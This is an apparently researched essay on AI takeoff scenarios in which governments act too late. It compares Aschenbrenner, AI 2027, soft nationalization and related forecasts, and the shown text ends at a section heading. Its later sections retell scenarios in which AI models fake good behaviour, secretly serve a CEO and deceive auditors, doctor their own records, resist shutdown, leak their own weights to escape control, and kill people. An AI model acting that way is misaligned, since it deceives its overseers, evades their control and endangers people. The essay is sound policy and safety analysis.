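# AI takeoff scenarios in which government acts too late

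## What does it mean for a government to act too late on AI?

In many forecasts of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI), officials at some point notice what the leading companies have built, and the state regulates the companies, supervises them or takes them over. In a government-involved scenario, the state acts while it can still gain real influence over the most advanced AI, whereas in a late-government scenario it acts after AI has become powerful enough to determine who holds power. The two kinds of scenario can have the same companies, machines and even laws, and differ only in the order of events.

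A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at important work to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. The idea that this period might be short goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often cited as 1966), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build something better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reprints the core paragraph at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

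*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research that produces AI, which is like having a larger and faster research staff, and the better systems that result enlarge the staff again. One convenient way to gauge the loop is the AI research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of ten, a year's worth of research takes about five weeks. Whether the multiplier keeps climbing depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

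Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI has decisive capability when a government can no longer stop it, or whoever controls it, using ordinary powers such as laws, courts, inspectors and police. AI could reach either level without the other. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, and such a system might conceivably be enough for a developer to escape government control. Conversely, a government might still be able to stop a superintelligent system by cutting off its electricity.

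### The warning window and the response delay

The warning window is the time between the first sign a government could reasonably act on and the arrival of decisive capability. The response delay is the time from that same sign to a measure that actually constrains AI development. The delay has four parts, and a government is late when

*noticing + understanding + deciding + carrying out > warning window*

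Whether a government counts as late depends heavily on when the clocks start. A reasonable first sign is something an official could put in front of a minister with a proposal attached, such as a serious accident or a company's own figures showing that AI now does most of its research. Good's 1965 paper was a warning of sorts, but no legislature could have done much with it at the time, and starting the clock there would make every government sixty years late. The response delay ends only when something binds the developers, so neither a hearing nor the passage of a statute that takes effect in two years ends it.

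Suppose a company's internal AI models begin to triple the speed of its research, and the company reports this to a regulator in a routine filing. Decisive capability is fourteen months away, though nobody knows that. Four months pass before anyone qualified reads the filing. Checking it, disputing it and explaining it to people in charge takes five more. Ministers and lawyers need four months to settle on an order, and the agency needs another five to hire inspectors and get them into the data centers. The inspectors arrive after eighteen months, four months too late. Someone who read in the newspaper in month thirteen that the head of government had signed the order would have thought the government was acting in time. If a specialist had read the filing within one month, and checking, disputing and explaining it had taken three, the inspectors would have arrived in month thirteen, one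 month before decisive capability.

The sum is a simplification because the four parts may overlap. For example, departments can draft an order while analysts still argue about the evidence. The length of the window can also change. Companies use new models internally, including for research, before the public can use them. A company that says little about this internal deployment can delay the first usable sign, which shortens the window. A half-measure that only slows research lengthens the window.

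### Not seeing, not believing, not acting

A state can lose those months through three different failures, which are easy to run together because they end the same way.

A government may not see an intelligence explosion coming. Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data that would reveal one exists only inside the AI companies, and that they could automate research substantially without anyone outside knowing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would notice one in advance. He observed that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard, which he attributed to a widely shared view that superintelligence was nowhere near. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the passage at length.

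The state may also see the signs but not understand or believe them. Officials can have the right numbers and dismiss them as marketing, or accept the numbers and miss what follows from them. The best-known statement of this worry is Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Matthew Barnett's survey of the field's terms, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), draws from it the point that people who could predict rapid change might still, under social pressure, fail to act until it was too late, in which case more data would not help them much.

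Finally, the state may understand the problem and still not act effectively. The agency that understands it may lack the legal power to act, two departments may want opposite things, or the measure may not work. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly drafted mechanism that could let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. Research at that company would then continue, even though the government had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act.

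The remedy depends on the cause of the delay. Mandatory reporting by companies helps a government notice sooner, but it does little if the cabinet thinks the reports are hype. Emergency powers do not help officials who cannot tell when to use them.

What any one official knows about AI does not show whether the state is responding to it. Seth Herd makes the optimistic case in *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work; ASI is superintelligence). Herd thinks politicians may well miss the implications until it is too late, but that national security staff as a group will not. He thinks that once they notice, the government can easily take control without formal nationalization, by sending "a couple of guys with guns" to tell the company that the government wants a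 say in every consequential decision.

Herd is probably right that somebody in a large security establishment would notice. But the politicians he expects to miss the point may be the ones who have to send the men with guns. An analyst can be fully convinced in month two, write a good memo, and still be waiting in month nine for someone with authority to take it up. Herd answers that existing security law probably suffices, and that legislators would change it very quickly if it did not. That answer is about how government decides and acts, so it needs more support than evidence that security staff pay attention.

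### Why the speed of takeoff does not settle it

For years, people usually approached this by asking how fast takeoff would be, in terms set by Bostrom's book. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarizes his scheme: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes a 2008 line in which Yudkowsky wrote of self-improvement reaching superintelligence within weeks or less. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord called takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades, which is closer to how people now use the words.

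On Bostrom's fast timescale, governments have almost no role, because no ministry can convene within minutes. The usual picture also assumed that governments would not be paying attention beforehand. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, filed under *Industrial Revolution* in a wiki of its posts, describes a sudden takeoff that comes without much warning, while conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away.

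By contrast, Barnett records that Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave institutions such as governments time to react. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that in such a takeoff concern would spread through society as the issue came to look imminent, perhaps until public support matched or exceeded that for work on climate change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another post from Astral Codex Ten, traces how the gradualist side of the debate passed from the economist Robin Hanson to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which a finance minister would be very unlikely to overlook.

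But government inattention was an assumption, and it doesn't follow from a fast takeoff. Bostrom himself thought governments might start paying attention. If prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be close, he expected the major intelligence agencies to start monitoring the relevant people, and he thought a state could then promptly nationalize any project that showed enough progress. Carrigan finds this politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security apparatus. Bostrom also worried that AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. That worry is now out of date. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. No government can miss construction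 on that scale, but it can still fail to notice how much of the research inside the buildings no longer involves people.

A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a long warning window either, because the window starts only when the first usable sign appears. If AI takes three years to go from human-level to decisive and that sign appears in month thirty, the government has six months. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one way this could happen. AI could improve steadily but make up so little of the economy that it barely affects output until it is about to become transformative. Anyone waiting for Christiano's four-year doubling would then wait too long. The word "slow" adds to the confusion. Many people use it to mean smooth, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out, and a smooth takeoff can be over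 sooner in calendar time than a jumpy one.

Governments can also fail to respond to a change that has been visible for years. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that people are more likely to halt a single project with a clear and well-argued danger than a gradual build-up in which each small step goes ahead without anyone carefully weighing the risk. The guess is based on what the post describes as very limited examples. The comparison with climate change is not entirely comforting either, because concern about it has been widespread for decades and policy has trailed well behind.

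A government can still act in time during a fast takeoff if it has prepared. If officials have already agreed what evidence would justify action, who decides and which powers they will use, most of the response delay is over before the first sign appears. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare early because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, while legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also urges work now on problems such as new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy.

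Luuk's simulations offer some support. Software agents search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses, and in some runs certain steps need an authorization that takes a set time. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one when no authorizations were required, but only 2.8 times faster when ten steps required them. The simulated agents cannot avoid these delays, so the result does not cover an agent that forges or bypasses its authorization, which many people who worry about fast takeoff expect a superintelligent agent to try.

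Barnett's catalogue includes a proposal by the researcher Tobias Baumann that comes close to the right comparison. Baumann suggested that people could measure takeoff in "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change, instead of clock time. Whether eighteen months is long enough for a state to act depends on whether it has a plan.

### Which governments?

The inequality differs for each government, because a measure constrains only the developers it can reach. The government that matters most is the one with ordinary powers over the leading developers, which most of the literature takes to be the United States. Chan and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, and all three are American companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the country might secure an effort to build superintelligence, starts from private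 American labs' belief that they are about to build it. The US government could license, inspect or commandeer these companies. Another government can set conditions on what they sell in its territory, but it cannot send inspectors into a data center in Texas. California, New York and the European Union have produced reporting rules for frontier AI, but Chan and colleagues judge that existing frameworks either cover internal research use inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

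China comes second, mostly as a rival. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats the Chinese Communist Party as the main source of espionage and sabotage against American labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to put government control on the agenda. In *IV. The Project*, he expects frightening demonstrations of AI to help persuade American officials that it is a decisive military technology. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warns that China "isn't at all out of the game yet".

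This framing leaves out China. The Chinese government might notice a takeoff at a Chinese company too late, just as the US government might with one in California, and a US order issued with a month to spare would not by itself stop a Chinese developer.

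## When do the main scenarios expect governments to step in?

The best-known scenarios follow the US government, and in most of them it gains some control over the leading AI companies before superintelligence arrives, but the time it then has varies. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government has roughly two or three years. In *AI 2027* (2025), the most detailed scenario of this kind, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, it has ten months after the first serious briefing, and only about four after the White House understands what that briefing meant.

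### A government project by 2027 or 2028

*The Project*, one of the essays Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, covers the government's role. He expected shocking jumps in AI capability by 2025 or 2026, and agents that start to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project is under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

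In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials change their minds partly because results replace extrapolation, and leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. The first frightening demonstrations also occur during this period, perhaps an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or one that breaks into critical systems unaided. He also thinks it fairly likely that the exposure of Chinese spies in American labs will play a major part, since every member of Congress would have a strong opinion about that. This makes his forecast more robust than it first looks, because a senator can be alarmed by espionage without any view on how an intelligence explosion works.

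He expects the labs to agree to merge more or less voluntarily, much as AI companies made "voluntary" commitments to the White House in 2023. He doesn't expect soldiers to seize the labs, though he doesn't rule out literal nationalization. The Defense Department might deal with AI companies much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and AI labs. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks ordinary regulation might suit slower AI development, but not a year in which the situation changes every week.

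Aschenbrenner insists that he is predicting government intervention: "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive." Yet he spends most of the essay explaining why the country will need the government to keep spies out and to stop chief executives from commanding something like a nuclear arsenal, and that need is weak evidence that the government will act. For the prediction itself, he relies largely on Covid and the atomic bomb, two cases in which Washington started slowly and then moved on an enormous scale, and he expects it to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" with AI too. Those precedents support his claim that the state will intervene forcefully, but they are much weaker evidence for his dates.

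And the dates matter, because there isn't much slack in them. A project that starts in 2027 has a year or two before the intelligence explosion begins. If Washington's mood turned two years later than he expects, the project would start in the middle of the explosion. Aschenbrenner sees this himself. He treats the government's involvement as inevitable and its timing as open, and he thinks a government that steps in only at the very end will find that other countries have already stolen the secrets. (By May 2026 the White House was weighing a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which is still a long way from a merged national project.)

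### AI 2027 as seen from the White House

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is a few months ahead of its rivals and uses each model to speed up research on the next. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

The government is involved almost from the start. In late 2026 the Defense Department quietly begins to buy more from OpenBrain, though procurement rules slow it down. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithm research. The company keeps the model in-house, and a few dozen US officials know what it can do.

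In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute, out of prudence, because the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop it. The officials are most interested in hacking. OpenBrain's model, Agent-2, is slightly worse at it than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. One cabinet member raises nationalization, but others call it premature. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalizing the company would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's defense contract. China steals the model soon afterward,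 and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what follows. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most people in government, so the administration concentrates on security, which it knows how to handle. OpenBrain's staff must get security clearances within two months. Some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs because managers fear they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Safety Institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised only to show it models before deployment. OpenBrain counts only external deployment, and Agent-3 runs internally.

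In July, the trailing American companies lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

In *AI 2027*, the White House finally grasps the intelligence explosion in August, when OpenBrain's research multiplier is about 25. The multiplier covers only algorithms and not the growth in computing power, so total progress speeds up by less. A multiplier of two or three had been easy to dismiss as the equivalent of good personal assistants, but at 25 it is obvious that AI systems are doing most of the research. Officials tighten chip export controls, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and plan to hand rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain if America's lead shrinks. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. Most of the administration's plans are meant to make AI improve faster. A much smaller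 group works on what to do if an AI goes rogue, which the government considers unlikely.

In the racing branch, the government needs almost no effort to notice what is happening, because the company briefs it in February. It then takes six months, until August, to understand the situation and two more, until October, to decide how to control the company. Superintelligence arrives in December, which leaves the government two months to carry out its decision.

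Research also moves much faster in the later months. Even if the multiplier had stayed at 25 from August on, four months would have produced more algorithmic research than eight years at the old pace, and in the story the multiplier reaches 50 by September. So the government has to make all of its decisions when progress is extremely fast, even though it did most of its learning when progress was relatively slow.

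*Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, has the US government waking up in early 2027. That fits February, when officials recognize the threat of a cyberweapon, but they don't recognize an intelligence explosion until August. Someone who reads only the summary could easily miss this difference.

The four-month figure comes from a single scenario, and the team behind it thought the pace of progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote it. The White House could therefore have anywhere from just over three weeks to twenty months, and twenty months is enough to pass a law and hire people to enforce it.

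### The same committee, two votes apart

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House, already nervous about the company's power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense staff protests. The story then splits over the committee's decision on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

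In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the American public mostly favors talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the President agrees. The committee gives the next model, Agent-5, more and more autonomy. By December cabinet members, senior legislators and military leaders consult it for hours every day and are becoming dependent on it. *AI 2027* describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the military, despite its discomfort, takes humans out of the loop. The AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

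In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside researchers. They find enough evidence of deception that the company shuts Agent-4 down. It goes back to an older model and builds a more transparent one, which multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

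The government makes its biggest move in November, when the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders accept this partly because they get places in the merged project. The Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials including the President, must approve any change to the document that sets out how the models should behave. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

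All this delays superintelligence by four months, to April 2028, which is surprisingly little for the largest intervention in the story. Even in this branch, the President later chooses to race China. The extra time is enough only because researchers use it to make very fast progress on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intended). In a note to *AI 2027*, the team says this ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome, and that they do not recommend it as a plan.

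The two endings start from the same facts and the same officials, and two committee members changing sides is enough to turn one into the other. In the race ending, the government has seats on the committee in October, when it could still have stopped the company, but the committee decides not to stop. The government's response delay never ends, because no measure ever constrains the research. A scenario can easily give a government influence over a company without having it slow the company's work.

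Congress plays only a small part in *AI 2027*. Its subpoenas draw attention but have little effect, and in the slowdown ending it approves some payments for displaced workers. One lesson in the scenario's summary is that a small group of company leaders and officials may make the pivotal decisions with little oversight, because the public will probably not know what the best models can do.

### The dates have moved

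When the AI Futures Project published the scenario, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI, not a deadline, and their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for superhuman coding by a year and a half. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In August 2026 the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

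In the story, AI takes over coding in March 2027, about fifteen months before mid-2028. If every later event moved back by the same fifteen months, the White House would grasp the situation in November 2028, the month of a presidential election, and superintelligence would arrive in March 2029. A new president would take office about halfway between the two. This estimate is crude, since the milestones aren't quite the same and the pace may differ.

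Officials have at least heard of the problem. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, the US government realizes in the late 2020s that it has no control while the race continues, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*.

### Control by degrees

In a third forecast, soft nationalization, the state gradually increases its control over AI companies through contracts, security rules and regulation, without taking ownership. It involves no dramatic event like Aschenbrenner's merged project or a President's emergency order. Its proponents offered the idea in 2024 as a correction to Aschenbrenner, whose Project they considered one of many possibilities and not the most likely.

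They sort the state's options into thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which run from mild to severe. Oversight can range from access to a company's monitoring data to officials who work permanently in its offices, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. Rules on development can range from a duty to report very large training runs, through prior approval and licensing, to a ban. The government can give a company advisers, then take seats on its board, then choose its executives. A 10–25% stake would give the government some influence, a "golden share" would give it a veto over major decisions, and a full buyout would make the company public property, as happened with the railroad company Conrail in 1976.

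The proponents think outright seizure is unlikely. American policymakers tend to believe that private competition produces innovation, so they would fear that a takeover would lose the country its lead in AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of their business, so a takeover would crash share prices and provoke enormous legal and political resistance. The government can also get most of what it wants without taking over the companies. If its concerns are hacking, weapons and Chinese access to the technology, it can regulate those areas and leave the rest of the business alone.

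These reasons not to intervene are good ones for a government that regards AI as an important industry, but weaker if it regards AI as the most important weapon ever built. Frightened governments have overridden markets before, and the more officials believe what the AI companies say about superintelligence, the less a fall in the stock market will deter them. The argument is therefore strongest for the early years, before officials believe the companies' claims.

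The harder problem is time. One proponent guessed that government involvement would grow over two to five years, as policymakers try one measure after another and see what works. *AI 2027* fits much the same measures into nine months. Its government adds security terms to a contract in February, requires clearances by the summer, joins a management committee in October and, in the slowdown ending, takes over the industry's computing power in November, which the scenario calls soft nationalization. A government that needed two years for these steps would still be on the early ones when superintelligence arrived.

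The forecast also implies that a government could take extensive control of AI companies without ending its response delay. Its proponents expect the United States not to slow frontier AI development unless rivals such as China agree to do the same. In one of their illustrations, set in 2029, the US government discovers that China has pulled ahead in AI-controlled drone swarms. It then puts representatives on company boards, demands security clearances, restricts who can use advanced chips and tells the labs to do more military work. Hardly any of these measures would delay a dangerous model.

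### How cheap is control?

Herd thinks that even the idea of soft nationalization makes government control sound harder than it would be. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, he imagines a government sending armed men, who stand for the state's monopoly on force. A company that moves abroad only changes which government sends them. When someone suggested that government involvement might look like OpenAI appointing Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, Herd agreed that this was the low end of the range and expected more to follow.

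Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise judges a private company the least likely kind of organization to turn a lead in AGI into power over everyone else. The company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force once it is clearly becoming extremely powerful. *AI researchers don't understand the state* makes a similar argument about why some researchers join a lab, which is the hope that the "good guys" will win the race. The winner would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly, which would mean gaining control of every government, and it is hard to see why governments would allow that.

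All three arguments are persuasive about who would win a confrontation that begins early, but they are less informative about whether it would begin early. In Forethought's scenario, the government steps in once the company's power has become clear, and in *AI 2027* it takes six months of briefings for that power to become clear.

A commenter on Herd's post raised a different worry, that technology companies can make a politician look bad in search results and news feeds, and that politicians know it. The companies also carry the messages officials would have to use to plan a takeover. Herd accepted that this might protect Google and Meta, but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't control media. The race ending suggests another way for a company to gain influence, since officials there rely on its model for advice about everything, presumably including what to do about the company.

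That story supports Herd's case in October, when the White House gets its committee without force, by expanding a contract. But the same White House gives up on replacing the chief executive because the staff protest, which complicates his case. Control looks easy when a company cooperates, and it becomes harder as the government comes to depend on the company's people and then on its models.

Herd calls his conclusion highly probable but not certain, and asks readers for scenarios in which it fails. He thinks existing security law would suffice, but says he is not a legal expert and consulted an OpenAI chatbot. He doesn't know whether he would rather have Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or the US government in charge of AGI. By 2025, he also considered it an open question whether governments would take control soon enough to slow the spread of AGI projects. This is an important concession,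 because government control would be worth much less once dozens of groups have AGI than when only one or two do.

### Who acts, when and with what power

The scenarios differ more on when governments step in than on why. In nearly all of them, officials first take AI seriously because of its military uses, espionage or a Chinese lead. Their first measures therefore protect the technology and often speed up its development. Only the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a separate, later decision to slow down, which is brought about by a leak to a newspaper.

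| Scenario | Who acts | When | Trigger | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The national security establishment, with money from Congress | Project under way between late 2026 and 2028; superintelligence by 2030 | Expert consensus and frightening demonstrations, perhaps exposed espionage | Effective direction of a merged national effort |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The White House and Defense Department | Briefing in February 2027, real understanding in August, committee in October; superintelligence in December | Fast progress, then a leaked memo and public anger | Seats on a joint committee, which votes to continue |
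| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The President and the joint committee | Same until October, emergency powers in November; superintelligence in April 2028 | Same | Shared control of one company with half the world's AI computing power |
| Soft nationalization | Many agencies, one step at a time | No fixed date; probably over several years | A series of national security worries | Any mix of levers, with full ownership as a last resort |
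| Herd | National security officials | Before superintelligence, with no date given | Visible military uses | A say in every consequential decision |

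## What happens in the scenarios where government comes too late?

Published scenarios describe five main ways in which government acts too late. A company may automate its research and keep the results to itself, or a chief executive may use AI to neutralize the officials who should be supervising him. A misaligned AI may act before anyone outside the company understands it. The government may choose to stay out, or everyone may see the danger and still make bad decisions under pressure. In each scenario, there is a point when government action could have changed the outcome, but the government doesn't know enough, doesn't believe the danger is real, or lacks the authority or capacity to act.

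### The best model stays inside the company

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains the fullest version of this route in its Take-off scenario. By mid-2026, AI agents have doubled the speed at which leading American companies improve their algorithms. The President presses the companies to cooperate with national security agencies, and officials join the companies' boards. He and his advisers worry about hacking and China, but doubt that AI will soon improve itself.

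In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, decides not to release its newest model and instead tunes it for internal use, leaving out safety measures that would have taken time. Research there now runs three times as fast as before. That autumn a few researchers begin to suspect that the models only pretend to behave well. Executives dismiss the concern, the government ignores a competitor's plea to slow down, and a whistleblower who goes public faces a smear campaign. At the end of the year FrontierAI releases an open model that is already five months out of date and claims to have reached AGI.

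By the summer of 2028, AI does nearly all of FrontierAI's research, and the President starts to worry about how much power the company holds. He asks the company to offer its internal model to the public in return for government contracts and fewer legal obstacles. The chief executive resists until the AI persuades him. By 2030, AI systems run entire organizations while people approve their recommendations. In the worse of the two endings, most of the advanced systems were misaligned all along, and in 2032 drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours.

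The best moment to intervene was in 2027, when FrontierAI stopped releasing its best model. A government with the right to test internal models could have seen what the company had, and might have heard from the worried researchers. But officials had sat on company boards since 2026, so a lack of information explains only part of the delay. They were also discounting the evidence they already had, and a disclosure rule would have sent more evidence to the same people.

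### A chief executive gets there first

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) uses the same company, OpenBrain, and the same dates as *AI 2027*. By July 2027, OpenBrain's CEO expects the government to realize soon what is happening and push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that refuses no requests and keeps no logs. In August, as the White House begins to grasp the intelligence explosion, he fends off calls for oversight in weekly briefings by arguing that it would slow progress and by citing the race with China. Meanwhile, he has his private AI corrupt the training of the company's other models so that they are secretly loyal to him.

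The government then issues an executive order that creates an Oversight Committee, removes the chief executive's special access and leaves him as one committee member among many. But the AI that the committee relies on works for him, and it talks ambitious members out of seeking more control. In early 2028 the committee and the AI lobby for a single national project, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down OpenBrain's American rivals. The rivals' leaders demand an audit for hidden loyalties, and the government agrees, but the AI fools the auditors.

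Nearly the same measures rescue the situation in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but here they strengthen the man they should restrain, because they come a few months after he has secured the AI's loyalty. The President had the authority to act, but before August he lacked information about the inside of the company and staff who could have caught an insider with administrator rights. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government could prevent this more easily than it could prevent misalignment. He proposes early transparency, tamper-proof oversight of every employee including the chief executive, and an end to internal models that will do anything they are asked.

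The story needs strong assumptions. One company must have a commanding lead, and its leader must want to seize power. Developers must also be able to give an AI the goals they choose, while nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner admits that these last two conditions are in tension, which is a problem for the plotter too, since he can't tell a loyal AI from one that is using him. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, guesses that there is a 2% to 20% chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI, provided that AI itself does not take over.

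A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks such a takeover is very unlikely without subtle manipulation by a loyal AI, and doubts that the manipulation would make it more than ten times as likely. The commenter calls the tenfold limit a low-confidence guess, and it may be too low if social media algorithms shift politics more easily than the commenter assumes.

### The AI escapes before the memo leaks

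Kokotajlo now thinks *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain switches it off. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the same dates but lets Agent-4 resist, and it gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only a month behind.

In September 2027 Agent-4 foresees that the staff may catch it, and it plans to escape. At the end of the month researchers circulate a memo about its behavior. In early October Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets Chinese hackers copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and covers up the theft. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* on October 10. The government orders a week of tests, and late in the month the President has Agent-4 shut down. By then, the stolen copy has allied with China's leading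 AI, and it soon sends further copies of itself to computers around the world. On November 5 it publishes its weights online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries.

Washington orders a shutdown within about three weeks of the newspaper story, which would be very fast for any government. The escape began before the story appeared, so a faster order would not have prevented the theft. Even an official who read the memo on the day researchers circulated it would have had perhaps a week to act. To be in time, the government would have had to step in earlier, when OpenBrain let a model that nobody could properly inspect help guard its own servers.

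The government lacks the information to act in time, and when it does get involved, it also lacks capacity. The Department of Energy oversees the tests in October, but two AI systems do the substantive testing by examining each other, using some tests that no human team could have designed unaided. Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and the human experts end up with an ambiguous result.

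### What a more competent government changes

This scenario is also close to a controlled comparison with *AI 2027*, because events follow the same timeline but the US government reacts somewhat more competently. The scenarios also differ in other ways, since this one has extra competitors, an AI that fights back, slightly easier alignment, and AI systems that are better at manipulating people.

The government's decisions improve considerably. In May or June, an AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four intensive-care patients die. Congress responds by passing a law that gives the Department of Energy the weights of frontier models for national security tests, and by providing $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October the President shuts down Agent-4 because it is more likely than not misaligned, whereas in *AI 2027* that decision depends on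 the divided committee. In November he transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris Labs, a more careful competitor. Elaris then uses 20% of its computing power for alignment and control, compared with 3% at OpenBrain. In December the United States, China and a few other countries sign a treaty that at first switches off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power.

China still steals Agent-2 early in 2027, and the public still learns about Agent-4 from a leak in October. The law on model weights has been in force since the summer, but it plays no visible part in exposing Agent-4. The better government decides faster and carries out its decisions more effectively, but it doesn't notice the critical problem any sooner. Humanity survives, but under a deal among the AI systems it loses three-quarters of space to the two misaligned ones. The result matches the slowdown ending more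 closely than the scenario's author expected.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with government. Competition pushes the companies to sell powerful agents early, which leads to the hospital deaths and means the public is already angry when the memo leaks. Elaris has largely aligned its model before the President gives it everyone else's computers. One reader objected that four deaths would be in the news for only a day, and that it would take about ten thousand to shift opinion that far. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises he runs.

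### The government stays out by choice

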